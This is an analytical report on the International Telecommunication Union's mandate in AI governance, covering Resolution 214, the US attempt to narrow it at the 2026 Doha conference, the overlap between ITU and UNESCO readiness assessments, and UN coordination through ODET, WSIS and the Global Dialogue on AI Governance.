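# ITU's place among UN bodies in AI governance and its overlap with UNESCO

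## What have governments authorized ITU to do on AI?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, writes technical standards for networks, and helps poorer countries get connected. It is based in Geneva and has 194 member states. Since 2017 it has also run AI for Good, a programme of summits and training on uses of artificial intelligence, and has become one of the UN's main actors on AI. The others are UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) in the UN Secretariat.

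ITU and UNESCO, unlike ODET, are specialized agencies, each with its own treaty, members, budget and governing body. The UN Secretary-General directs ODET's staff but not the agencies, and the General Assembly can ask the agencies to take on a task but cannot order them to. So what ITU may do on AI depends mainly on what its member states have written into its treaty and resolutions.

### How ITU gets its mandate

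ITU's work falls into three sectors. The radiocommunication sector (ITU-R) deals with spectrum and satellites. The standardization sector (ITU-T) studies technical, operating and tariff questions and issues voluntary standards called ITU Recommendations. The development sector (ITU-D) advises and trains governments, mostly in developing countries. Companies and universities take part in the sectors, but only states can set ITU's mandate.

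States use that power at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. The conference can amend the treaty and elects ITU's Secretary-General, the deputy, the directors of the three sector bureaux and the member states that sit on the Council, according to a briefing by the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, or CTU (2026). ITU (2026) explains in its training slides for delegates that governments that have submitted credentials may vote and sign the Final Acts, the package of adopted texts. Between conferences, the Council of 48 member states acts as the governing body, according to ITU's (2026) account of that year's Council session.

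The standardization and development sectors also each hold a conference every four years to pass resolutions for that sector, which rank below those of the Plenipotentiary Conference. None of the AI resolutions at any level obliges a state to regulate AI in a particular way. Members use them to instruct ITU and sometimes to invite each other to act.

### Resolution 214

ITU had been working on AI for about five years before its highest body adopted a text on the subject at the 2022 Bucharest conference (PP-22). The United States and Canada filed one proposal, European administrations filed another, and delegates merged the two, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a November 2026 CircleID article by Anthony Rutkowski, principal of the firm Netmagic Associates. The merged text, ITU's *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence*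 (2022), went through seven versions between 1 and 6 October. Four years later, the United States tried to rewrite the resolution.

In *Resolution 214* (2022), governments decided that ITU should do two things "within its mandate and core competencies". The first is to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), including studies, information-sharing and capacity building on AI that makes networks more efficient. The second is to foster a telecommunications "ecosystem" in which others can deploy AI. This means ITU may help operators use AI to run a mobile network, and may help a country build the network its people need to use AI.

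How much this limits ITU depends on whether "ICTs" includes AI. The resolution's wording favours a narrower reading that leaves AI out, because it describes AI throughout as supporting ICTs or being supported by them, which would be odd if AI were simply one of them. On a broader reading, AI is itself an information technology, and the phrase excludes almost nothing.

In the preamble, governments also noted that many other bodies were already developing "standards and principles for AI technologies" within their own mandates. They named UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, and the joint technical committee of the standards organizations ISO and IEC. UNESCO's members had adopted a Recommendation on AI ethics the year before. The word "standards" appears in this passage about other bodies' work but not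 in the list of what ITU itself should do, although governments did instruct the directors of the bureaux to keep supporting their sectors' AI work, including standardization. The words "governance", "regulation" and "ethics" do not appear at all.

One instruction is much wider than the rest. Governments told ITU's Secretary-General to continue working with other UN agencies "to realize the benefits of AI use cases for sustainable development", through AI for Good among other channels. The use cases are not limited to telecommunications and could involve crop disease or flood warning. But ITU is expected to work with partners, and elsewhere in the resolution governments recognized the roles of the World Health Organization in e-health and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in e-agriculture. The instruction allows ITU to help with such applications but does not appear to give it authority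 to set the rules for them.

Resolution 214 therefore gives ITU a fairly narrow core task and broad permission to cooperate, and it contains no prohibition. Governments told the Secretary-General to "focus" ITU's AI efforts on networks, which does not rule out some work in other areas. They also required a yearly report to the Council on ITU's AI activities, so members have had a regular chance to object.

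### What the two sector conferences added

The standardization sector's assembly met in New Delhi in October 2024 and spelled out what the Bucharest text had left implicit. In ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), delegates instructed the study groups, the expert committees that draft standards, to keep applying AI to telecommunications when they write Recommendations, guidelines, best practices and assessment procedures. The subjects they listed were network operation and management, energy, reliability, security, AI-enabled networks and protocols, services and applications, and the Internet of Things. They also asked the director of the standardization bureau to give developing countries technical guidance on implementing international standards.

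Two changes in the preamble's wording matter for ITU's later claims. The preamble now mentions "trustworthiness", both as a quality that standards should give to AI-enabled networks and as a topic for dialogue among states and companies. It also recognizes the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI), which ITU and UNESCO co-chair, as a foundation for AI work across the UN system. The instructions, however, are still tied to "telecommunications/ICTs" in almost every line, and they apply within the study groups' existing mandates. Delegates also invited members to use a Council working group to monitor what ITU does on AI, which suggests that some of them wanted oversight of that work.

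The development conference in Baku followed in November 2025. Its Resolution 91, printed in ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Provisional Final Report* (2025), came closer to policy. Delegates gave ITU-D the job of helping member states build the basic infrastructure for AI adoption. They also told the director of the development bureau to help states identify strategic goals and to help them assess their readiness, drawing on the bureau's expertise in "policy guidance, infrastructure development and capacity building". A government can cite the resolution when it asks ITU for advice on a national AI plan.

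In the third decision of the same resolution, the Baku delegates tied the sector's AI activities to the mandate that the Plenipotentiary had given in 2022. They restated that mandate as two tasks: strengthening networks to support AI and using AI to make networks more efficient. A few lines later, the resolution opens the way to policy advice, but even the help with strategic goals is to concentrate on the "telecommunication/ICT pillars" that AI affects. Neither sector conference could have enlarged the Plenipotentiary's mandate, and the Baku delegates put that limit in writing.

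### What ITU does with the mandate

Governments required ITU to report annually on its AI work. The Secretary-General sent one such account, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), to the Council on 30 March. It describes an internal review that counted more than 100 AI activities and over 40 staff actively working on them. The secretariat sorted the activities into three pillars: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. It asked the Council to note the report and requested more money in a separate document. The review also considered which activities to end, so the count covers existing activities and may not reflect what ITU plans to do.

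Much of this work is clearly within ITU's mandate. Tools for managing 5G networks with machine learning and software that monitors radio spectrum fit the core of Resolution 214. A map of places that mobile emergency alerts cannot reach also fits. An AI advisory service for small farmers in Lesotho has little to do with telecommunications, but ITU runs it with the FAO, and the clause on use cases allows that kind of cooperation. School clubs that teach robotics to children in five African countries are further from the core of the mandate, but they too can be justified under AI for Good if "use cases" is read broadly.

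Other tasks come from outside ITU. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, and ITU is part of the joint secretariat for both, with UNESCO and ODET. In a later resolution, the Assembly gave the IAWG-AI work on mapping the UN's training programmes. ITU openly relies on such resolutions, describing its whole AI portfolio as resting on mandates from "multiple ITU and United Nations (UN) resolutions". This is a reasonable argument, since nearly the same states belong to both bodies, but an Assembly request does not amend ITU's own rules. According to the report, the Assembly addressed its request on the panel and the Dialogue to the UN Secretary-General, who was to draw on capacities across the UN system.

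ITU's policy work on AI fits its mandate from governments least well. In October 2025 ITU launched a course called "AI governance in practice", which drew participants from 33 countries to its first session in Geneva. The course covers ethics, cybersecurity and legal frameworks, and participants draw up five-year AI governance roadmaps. ITU also supports national AI strategies and regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings for testing AI under a regulator's supervision. With UNICEF and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, it led the drafting of a joint statement on children's rights and AI, published in January 2026.

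The strongest textual basis for such work is "capacity building" in Resolution 214 and "policy guidance" in Resolution 91, together with the permission to work with other UN agencies. These provisions cover helping a telecommunications regulator understand how AI will affect its networks. They are a weak basis for a general roadmap for governing AI, including its ethics, because the Baku delegates linked their policy language to telecommunications and to the 2022 resolution. It is probably fair to say that most of ITU's AI activity follows from some resolution, while some of its policy work goes beyond the texts without breaking any express rule. The Council's repeated receipt of these reports suggests some tolerance of the practice but does not authorize it.

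### The contest in Doha

The United States next proposed an express rule. Before the Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26) opened in Doha on 9 November 2026, governments had filed six proposals on Resolution 214. Rutkowski's CircleID article lists the other five as coming from the African Telecommunications Union, the European regional body CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China jointly with India and Viet Nam. He calls those five modest.

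According to Rutkowski, a critic of the proposal, the American text would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. This description relies on his account, but the filing itself is on record. ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the public register of the American contributions, lists it as Addendum 10, posted on 25 October, about two weeks before the conference opened.

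If the description is accurate, a prohibition would be a large change. Resolution 214 neither authorizes nor forbids work on AI governance, and the secretariat has done such work. The prohibition would end the governance course and the advice on AI regulation. It would also be hard to reconcile with ITU's seat in the secretariat of a UN dialogue on AI governance. Work on AI inside networks, including most of the standards, could continue much as before.

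In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), filed in March, the United States asked for no changes to ITU's Constitution and Convention. It argued that they are clear and flexible enough and that stability matters. It instead sought to limit ITU's AI work through a resolution, which a later conference can revise again.

The filing matched US positions elsewhere in the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, AP (2026) reported. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a declaration on AI opportunity in Washington and urged governments not to approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". IANS interpreted the event as a rejection of any global framework in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump was blunter at the General Assembly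 on 22 September, saying that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also announced that the technology was now officially called super intelligence. Later speakers still said "artificial intelligence", as Borenstein (2026) observed in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, so the new name may find little support in Doha.

The United States has accepted some international language on AI. In February it joined China, the EU and others in endorsing a declaration at India's AI summit, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). It has also stayed engaged with ITU. It supported a second term for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American elected Secretary-General at the 2022 conference, and the Doha conference re-elected her. American business had campaigned for her the first time. The United States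 Council for International Business welcomed her election in 2022, and in the same report praised US negotiators for resisting ambitious changes to ITU's resolution on Internet Protocol networks. The US policy of keeping an American at the head of the agency and its remit narrow is consistent and predates the dispute over AI.

The conference closed on 27 November. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability and to build technical expertise in developing countries. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) also lists AI among the subjects agreed on, along with ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration.

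None of this settles who prevailed on Resolution 214, because security, interoperability and training would fit the 2022 text, a somewhat broader version, or even the American one, which by Rutkowski's account was aimed at governance, regulation and ethics and left technical standards alone. ITU conferences usually decide by consensus, which makes it as hard for one state to impose a ban as for the rest to widen a mandate over its objection. A compromise or a lightly edited text therefore seems likelier than a clear win for either side, though this is a guess based on procedure. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricted them to authorized users, as CircleID reported on 28 November, so the 2022 Bucharest text is still the latest version of the mandate available to the public.

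## How do ITU and UNESCO divide the work, and where do they overlap?

ITU and UNESCO both now assess countries' readiness for AI, train officials and help governments write national strategies. The usual account, that UNESCO supplies the ethics and ITU the technology, fairly describes what each does best but is less accurate about who does what. For the parts of this shared work that concern ethics and regulation, UNESCO has much clearer instructions from its members than ITU does.

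### UNESCO's Recommendation

Those instructions come from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 of UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. The Director-General convened a group of experts to prepare a draft, then sent it to a special committee of technical and legal experts (Kaushik, 2021, *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*). Governments had chosen the committee's members, so states helped shape the wording before they voted on it.

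The text starts from human rights, human dignity and protection of the environment, and adds principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight of AI systems. Most of its practical content is in eleven policy areas. OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists governance, data, education, labour markets, health and the environment among them.

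The more specific advice to governments includes promoting open data, for example through repositories of publicly funded data and source code, and encouraging companies to let scientists use their data. UNESCO (2025) quoted both passages in a submission to the UN's commission on science and technology for development.

The Recommendation also opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. These provisions are not binding, although Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* calls them explicit bans. A state that voted for the Recommendation could ignore it without penalty. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that states apply the text voluntarily and that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance.

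In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, member states noted that countries were at different stages of readiness and gave UNESCO the task of developing a method to assess it. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) presents this method and a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, as the core of its programme for implementing the Recommendation. In the foreword, Gabriela Ramos, then head of UNESCO's work on social and human sciences, wrote that industry self-regulation is insufficient and that UNESCO hoped to help states build "robust AI regulation". Resolution 214, by contrast, centres ITU's AI work on telecommunications networks.

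The Readiness Assessment Methodology covers a whole country, including its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. UNESCO launched it in Prague in December 2022 and said in its 2025 submission that over 70 countries were carrying it out, a figure that includes unfinished assessments. India released its report in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

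Donors have paid for much of this growth. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds projects in 15 countries, Japan funds projects in 24, and the European Commission funds one project covering 18. If the lists do not overlap, these donors account for 57 countries, so the programme's reach depends heavily on what they are willing to fund.

The Ethical Impact Assessment examines how well AI systems themselves fit the Recommendation's values and principles. It is at an earlier stage. The European Commission project is piloting it alongside the readiness assessment in the same 18 countries, whose governments have not necessarily adopted it. Under UNESCO's standard plan, staff present it at the workshop that closes a readiness assessment, and the national team then discusses whether to use it.

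### What the inter-agency group can do

The split between ethics and technology comes from the UN itself. In October 2020, the High-level Committee on Programmes, which coordinates policy across UN organizations, decided to create a UN working group on AI (IAWG-AI) led jointly by UNESCO and ITU. The committee is part of the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), where the heads of those organizations meet. UN CEB's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* describes the group as combining the UN's "ethical and technological pillars".

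The phrase describes the two leaders but does not divide tasks between them. The group first met in March 2021 and later organized its work into streams on ethics and human rights, training, procurement, education, justice, industry and foresight, a list that does not reserve any subject for one agency.

The group has grown quickly, from over 40 member entities in ITU slides from around 2024 to almost 50 in a November 2025 submission by ITU (2025) and over 60 in the March 2026 report to the Council. ITU's web page about the group lists "over 50", so the exact number is uncertain.

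ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes the group's transition, as it entered its sixth year, into a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" with ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. The November 2025 submission still described the two agencies as co-chairs, and the March 2026 report describes the new arrangement, so the change probably came between the two. It makes the group look permanent and keeps both agencies at its centre, but the published descriptions mention no new powers.

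According to those descriptions, the group has three main jobs: sharing information, building expertise inside the UN, and helping agencies cooperate when they train governments. Its sub-teams report to the wider group, which reports to the High-level Committee. Through the group, UNESCO can learn that ITU is planning a tool similar to its own, and other members of the group can suggest that the two build one together. But the group cannot stop either agency, because specialized agencies answer to their own members and the group's listed functions do not include approving or vetoing projects. ITU and UNESCO also lead the group, although theirs is the overlap it would most need to police.

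The group has still produced joint work, including ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, and its members contributed to the process that led to UNESCO's Recommendation. ITU's slides also list "AI Readiness Tools" among the group's joint efforts. Yet ITU started its own readiness project in 2024, more than a year after UNESCO launched its assessment.

### Where both agencies advise governments

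Governments created part of the overlap. UNESCO's members asked for a readiness assessment in 2021, and ITU's members asked for similar help in their 2025 Baku resolution. Both secretariats therefore have a mandate from many of the same governments.

A ministry is most likely to notice the overlap in advice on national AI strategies. UNESCO intends its country reports to help governments write or strengthen these strategies. ITU supports them too, and in July 2026 it launched the AI for Good Lab, which offers governments readiness assessments and policy toolkits for the same purpose. PR Newswire's *The ITU's AI for Good Lab launches to help developing economies* (2026) lists "National AI readiness and policy" as one of the Lab's three areas of support.

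In its March 2026 report, ITU also announced a guide, *From AI Readiness Analysis to Action*, meant to turn assessments into prioritized roadmaps. UNESCO's readiness assessment and ITU's course on AI governance each end in a roadmap too, so a small country that used all three could have three separate roadmaps.

The two agencies coordinate better on training. ITU lists the Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector programme as a joint activity with UNESCO. The programme teaches public servants to assess the risks of an AI system and to design an AI-based public service, and it pays fellows' course fees. The agencies also train officials separately. ITU offers its governance course, and UNESCO trains national teams in the Recommendation when a readiness assessment begins.

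In policy guidance, the two agencies usually start with different parts of government. ITU works through telecommunications regulators, who at its 2025 symposium adopted guidelines on their role as "digital ecosystem builders". UNESCO works through its national commissions and whichever ministry handles AI. In many countries the same office will deal with both agencies, and UNESCO's model for a national assessment team includes the ICT ministry. ITU also surveys its members on their AI policies, infrastructure and training needs, and UNESCO's assessors ask about all three.

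UNESCO works on technology as well as ethics. One of its projects in Eastern Africa used an AI chatbot to give people evacuation and recovery information around natural hazards. ITU coordinates the AI work of Early Warnings for All, a UN initiative with a closely related aim. UNESCO has good reason to run such projects, given its long-standing role in science, and ITU has good reason to care whether AI in networks is trustworthy. Their work therefore overlaps, even though ITU is labelled the technology agency and UNESCO the ethics agency.

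The UN Development Programme (UNDP) also works in this field. It had completed 26 national AI assessments by July 2026 and had 10 more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). Agencies can build on each other's work. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), for instance, takes UNESCO's Recommendation as its starting point.

### If a country did both readiness assessments

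If a ministry signed up for both UNESCO's assessment and ITU's, an independent consultant or research organization would do most of the work for UNESCO's, supported by a national team from government, universities, civil society and business. They would answer questions in five areas: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The ministry would receive a public country report and a roadmap drawn up with UNESCO, and could ask for a new assessment later. UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries.

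ITU used a quite different method in its interim report *AI Ready* (2026), starting with local projects that applied AI to practical problems such as managing fires. ITU and 88 experts from 38 countries looked at what the projects needed and derived 13 dimensions of readiness, which relate to six factors: data, research, infrastructure for deployment, standards, open-source software, and "sandboxes" for testing.

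The ministry would assess itself by loading reports and case studies into ITU's toolkit, which is built on a large language model and would return a dashboard, a gap analysis and recommendations. It could give extra weight to national priorities such as agriculture. Companies and NGOs could use the toolkit too. ITU scheduled the pilot for July 2026, so the toolkit has had far less use than UNESCO's.

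Despite the different methods, many of the items are the same or close to it:

| Subject | UNESCO | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Mobile and broadband subscriptions, download speed, 3G coverage | Mobile and broadband subscriptions, download speeds, network coverage |
| Computing | Data centres per person, distance to the nearest one | Number of data centres, computing capacity per person |
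| Skills | Science and technology graduates, AI degrees, public courses | Science and technology graduates, access to AI courses, ICT skills |
| Research | Spending, publications, ethical AI research | Spending, AI publications |
| National strategy | Whether one exists, with its ethics, budget, consultation and evaluation | Whether one exists, with its ethics framework and policy tools |
| Data | Protection, sharing and access laws | Quality, labelling, diversity, bias checks |
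| Legal protection | Due process, freedom of information, online safety | Legal questions out of scope |

A country that did both would therefore repeat some work, mainly in the first five rows. Most of that repetition takes little extra effort, because UNESCO plans to fill in many of the infrastructure figures in advance from existing databases, and several of its connectivity figures come from ITU statistics. The ministry might also be able to load its UNESCO report into ITU's toolkit, which accepts such documents.

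The demanding parts of the two methods overlap much less. UNESCO's assessors have to consult widely and judge whether laws work in practice, and ITU's method has no real equivalent. ITU turns ethics into measures of trustworthiness, safety and compliance with local rules, so it could miss problems in the rules themselves. But ITU examines more closely whether a country's data are good enough to train a useful system, including the consistency of the labels and the use of local languages.

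Receiving two sets of recommendations would be a bigger problem for a ministry than answering repeated questions. One set would come from a national consultation and the other from software that applies the user's own priorities, and the ministry would have to reconcile them itself. ITU says it will map its framework to others after the first round of self-assessments and feedback in 2026. Mapping it first would have been more helpful, since UNESCO's tool was already in use when ITU began.

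UNESCO's assessments are meant to support ethical AI, but their results include problems that ITU exists to work on, which suggests why the two agencies' subjects are hard to separate. In Kenya, assessors reported internet connectivity of 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban areas, with most data centres in Nairobi. In South Africa, they found that only 15% of people had basic ICT skills.

### Cooperation between agencies with different members

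ITU and UNESCO documents show overlap but no open dispute. The agencies describe each other as partners in the IAWG-AI, the training programme, the UN AI Resource Hub and the joint secretariat of the Global Dialogue. Their partnership predates their work on AI, since they set up the Broadband Commission together in 2010 to promote internet access. Agencies seldom criticize each other in official reports, so the lack of open dispute is weak evidence of harmony. Duplicate projects are not evidence of rivalry either, because a lack of coordination would explain them just as well.

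Member states have been more open about their disagreements, and the two agencies will soon have different memberships. On 22 July 2025 the United States told UNESCO that it would leave. Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reported that the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 and that the country remains a full member until then. It is the third American withdrawal, and according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*, the government's stated reason was that staying was "not in the national interest". The United States was also outside UNESCO in 2021, between its second withdrawal and its return in 2023, so it took no part in adopting the Recommendation.

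The United States remains a member of ITU, where it can still file proposals and delay consensus. From January 2027, UNESCO's members will be able to expand its work on AI ethics without the United States voting against it, while ITU's members will have to negotiate with a government that wants ITU out of the subject. That may make it easier to agree on new guidance at UNESCO. The guidance would probably have less influence on the American companies that build many of the leading AI systems, because their government would have had no part in it.

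The two American positions also work against each other. If the United States succeeds in confining ITU to networks, governments that still want UN advice on AI regulation will have more reason to go to UNESCO, where the United States will have given up its say.

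## Who coordinates the UN's AI work, and is it too fragmented?

At least three bodies coordinate the UN's work on AI: the IAWG-AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead; ODET, which answers to the Secretary-General; and the United Nations Group on the Information Society, an older inter-agency body for digital policy as a whole. None of them can give orders to a specialized agency, and no one is clearly in charge of the coordination. People who work with the UN disagree about how much that matters.

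### From envoy to office

ODET grew out of a single adviser's post. In 2019 Secretary-General António Guterres's panel on digital cooperation suggested an envoy to provide "light-touch coordination" among the many groups working on technology. Guterres then made the envoy an adviser to the UN's leadership and a first point of contact for governments and companies. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, has held the job since 2022.

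In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation covering subjects from internet access to AI. According to UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the General Assembly decided on 24 December to set up a new office, ODET, which replaced the envoy's office on 1 January 2025 with Gill still as its head.

UN ODET calls itself the "system-wide focal point" for digital and emerging technologies, but its powers are modest. It can convene agencies, collect information from them and advise the Secretary-General. The envoy's office had promised to coordinate "with full respect for the mandates" of other UN bodies, which in practice means with their consent. ODET's influence comes mostly from its closeness to the Secretary-General and its role in following up the Compact.

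Governments have been careful not to give ODET a larger role. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted that December, notes that ODET exists to "facilitate" coordination and should work closely with existing mechanisms. It also calls for a stronger United Nations Group on the Information Society, with a chair that rotates yearly and a secretariat provided by ITU, and describes that group as the UN's inter-agency mechanism for policy coherence "on digital matters". The document therefore gives both bodies a role in coordinating digital policy at the UN.

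### The Geneva track and the New York track

The document gives two answers on who coordinates this work because governments have built two processes. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, set digital development goals called action lines and divided them among UN agencies. ITU runs much of the follow-up, including an annual forum that it set up with UNESCO and two other UN bodies. The Global Digital Compact, negotiated in New York two decades later, overlaps with much of WSIS, and ODET supports its follow-up.

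The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, described this in 2025 as a struggle in which UN organs "vie for influence, resources, and relevance". By its account, ODET saw WSIS as competition, and the agencies in Geneva and Paris feared losing control of digital policy to New York. ITU, UNESCO and the UN commission that oversees WSIS lobbied governments to integrate the two processes, but this left open which would absorb the other. The group expected both to continue in parallel with little integration.

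Much of this account rests on unnamed "long-time observers" and on what people commonly say inside the UN, so it is better evidence of how insiders see the relationship than of what ODET intended. Officials describe the relationship more warmly in public. Digital Watch's *Towards a unified digital future* reports that Gill told a Geneva session in July 2025 that the Compact already incorporates WSIS principles and should rely on existing mechanisms such as the WSIS Forum. Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026) reports that UNESCO's Guilherme Canela later argued that WSIS supplies the "how" and the Compact the higher-level goals. Officials would probably say such things whether or not their offices were competing. Still, Gill conceded something the agencies wanted, which was to keep their existing mechanisms in place.

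The twenty-year review of WSIS, which ended on 17 December 2025, kept both tracks. Governments asked the ITU-supported group to present a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact in 2026. They called for the WSIS Forum to continue every year. They also made the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion open to companies and civil society, a permanent UN body and left its secretariat with a department in New York. The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025) called this the only notable thing about the outcome.

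During the review, the G77 group of developing countries sought stronger commitments on AI training and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted WSIS to stay neutral between technologies, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). The final text was closer to the EU's position. It left AI governance mostly to the Compact's new bodies and asked the IAWG-AI to set up a training fellowship for officials.

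ITU therefore kept its place in digital coordination but did not gain control of AI governance through WSIS. The agreement was described as a consensus, but *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Iran all dissociated themselves from parts of the text.

### How the secretariat was negotiated

On 26 August 2025, governments adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Compact's two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms and publish a yearly summary of existing research, which is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. Neither body covers military AI.

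ITU, UNESCO and ODET now form a joint secretariat for these bodies, with support from the Secretary-General's executive office. In its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange suitable support from across the UN system, including from the IAWG-AI, "within existing resources and mandates", but did not specify this arrangement.

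Negotiators arrived at this wording in stages. In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* proposed a secretariat "located within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies", which could have meant a New York office that consulted the other agencies. Costa Rica and Spain, which were leading the talks, issued the first full draft on 19 March. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, they named ODET, ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff and expertise.

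In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), seven civil society organizations and three academics and policy experts said they were "deeply concerned" that the list left out the UN human rights office. In its line-by-line response (ICC, 2025), the International Chamber of Commerce had no comment on the same paragraph.

By 4 June the draft no longer named the three bodies. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), referred only to "system-wide capacities". In the next draft, dated 24 June, the negotiators added the IAWG-AI. ITU and UNESCO lead that group, so the addition brought both agencies back without naming them. The drafts give no reasons for either change, so attributing either one to the civil society letter or to a fight between agencies would be a guess. They do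 show that governments considered naming the three bodies, chose not to, and left the decision to the Secretary-General, who picked the same three.

Governments also dropped proposals that would have centralized more authority in New York. In May the negotiators proposed a "Plenary on AI", a standing body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and help choose who appointed its members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* also describes a proposed declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. The next draft left out the plenary. Negotiators reduced the declaration to consultations on "common understandings", which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold.

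Governments also compromised on the venues. The March draft placed the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025, but governments held only a launch meeting there and held the first full session in Geneva, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. The Dialogue will alternate between the two cities.

### Who does what, and how the first Dialogue went

The partners have split the leadership of the Panel and the Dialogue. Guterres said in February 2026 that Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which ODET, ITU and UNESCO staff together (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first Dialogue, while the Secretary-General invited governments.

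None of this came with a budget. At the press conference, a reporter noted that the UN had warned it could run out of money in July, the month of the Dialogue, and asked how it would support the Panel. Guterres said he was sure funding could be found for something of global interest. The shortage probably favours ITU and UNESCO, which have their own budgets and staff, although nobody has published what each partner spends.

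The United States let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus but voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026. The appointments, which included two Americans, were approved 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert. According to AP, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the Panel went far beyond the UN's authority and expertise, and criticized how its members were chosen. ITU, ODET and UNESCO had reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates, so her second objection was partly to their work.

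The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

The organizers of the UN Global Dialogue received 1,532 written submissions before it opened. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety highest, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Member states' demand for capacity-building helps explain why the UN's AI work includes so much training and advice.

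The two days produced no negotiated text. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that found convergence on four broad points, including that human rights must count throughout an AI system's life and that no single government or company can govern AI alone. The UN says it avoided negotiation so that every country could take part on an equal footing. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that an unnegotiated summary carries less political weight.

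The high attendance for a new meeting shows that ITU and UNESCO can organize such an event, but it gives little indication of whether the Dialogue will change what any government does. The session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 will be a harder test because of the consultations on common understandings. Its co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. ITU and UNESCO were coordinators for the first session only, and the UN has not said who will coordinate the New York session.

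### Is it too fragmented?

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Dialogue, called the global AI landscape "very, very fragmented" in an interview with eTrade for all and said he hoped the meeting could be a "Dialogue of the dialogues". The Dialogue adds another forum, so it can reduce fragmentation only if it replaces some of the existing ones or at least connects them.

At a 2024 session in Geneva, Sorina Teleanu of the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats, warned that separate reviews of WSIS, the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals could overload small missions. A Belgian diplomat added that digital policy expertise had built up in Geneva, and that colleagues in New York had to ask those in Geneva many questions before they could negotiate. Both remarks come from a machine-generated transcript, Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact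 process* (2024).

Holding meetings side by side helps a little. In July 2026 delegates could attend the Dialogue, AI for Good and the WSIS Forum in one trip to Geneva, although the Dialogue and AI for Good required separate registrations. A country with two or three people working on digital policy still has to prepare for each meeting.

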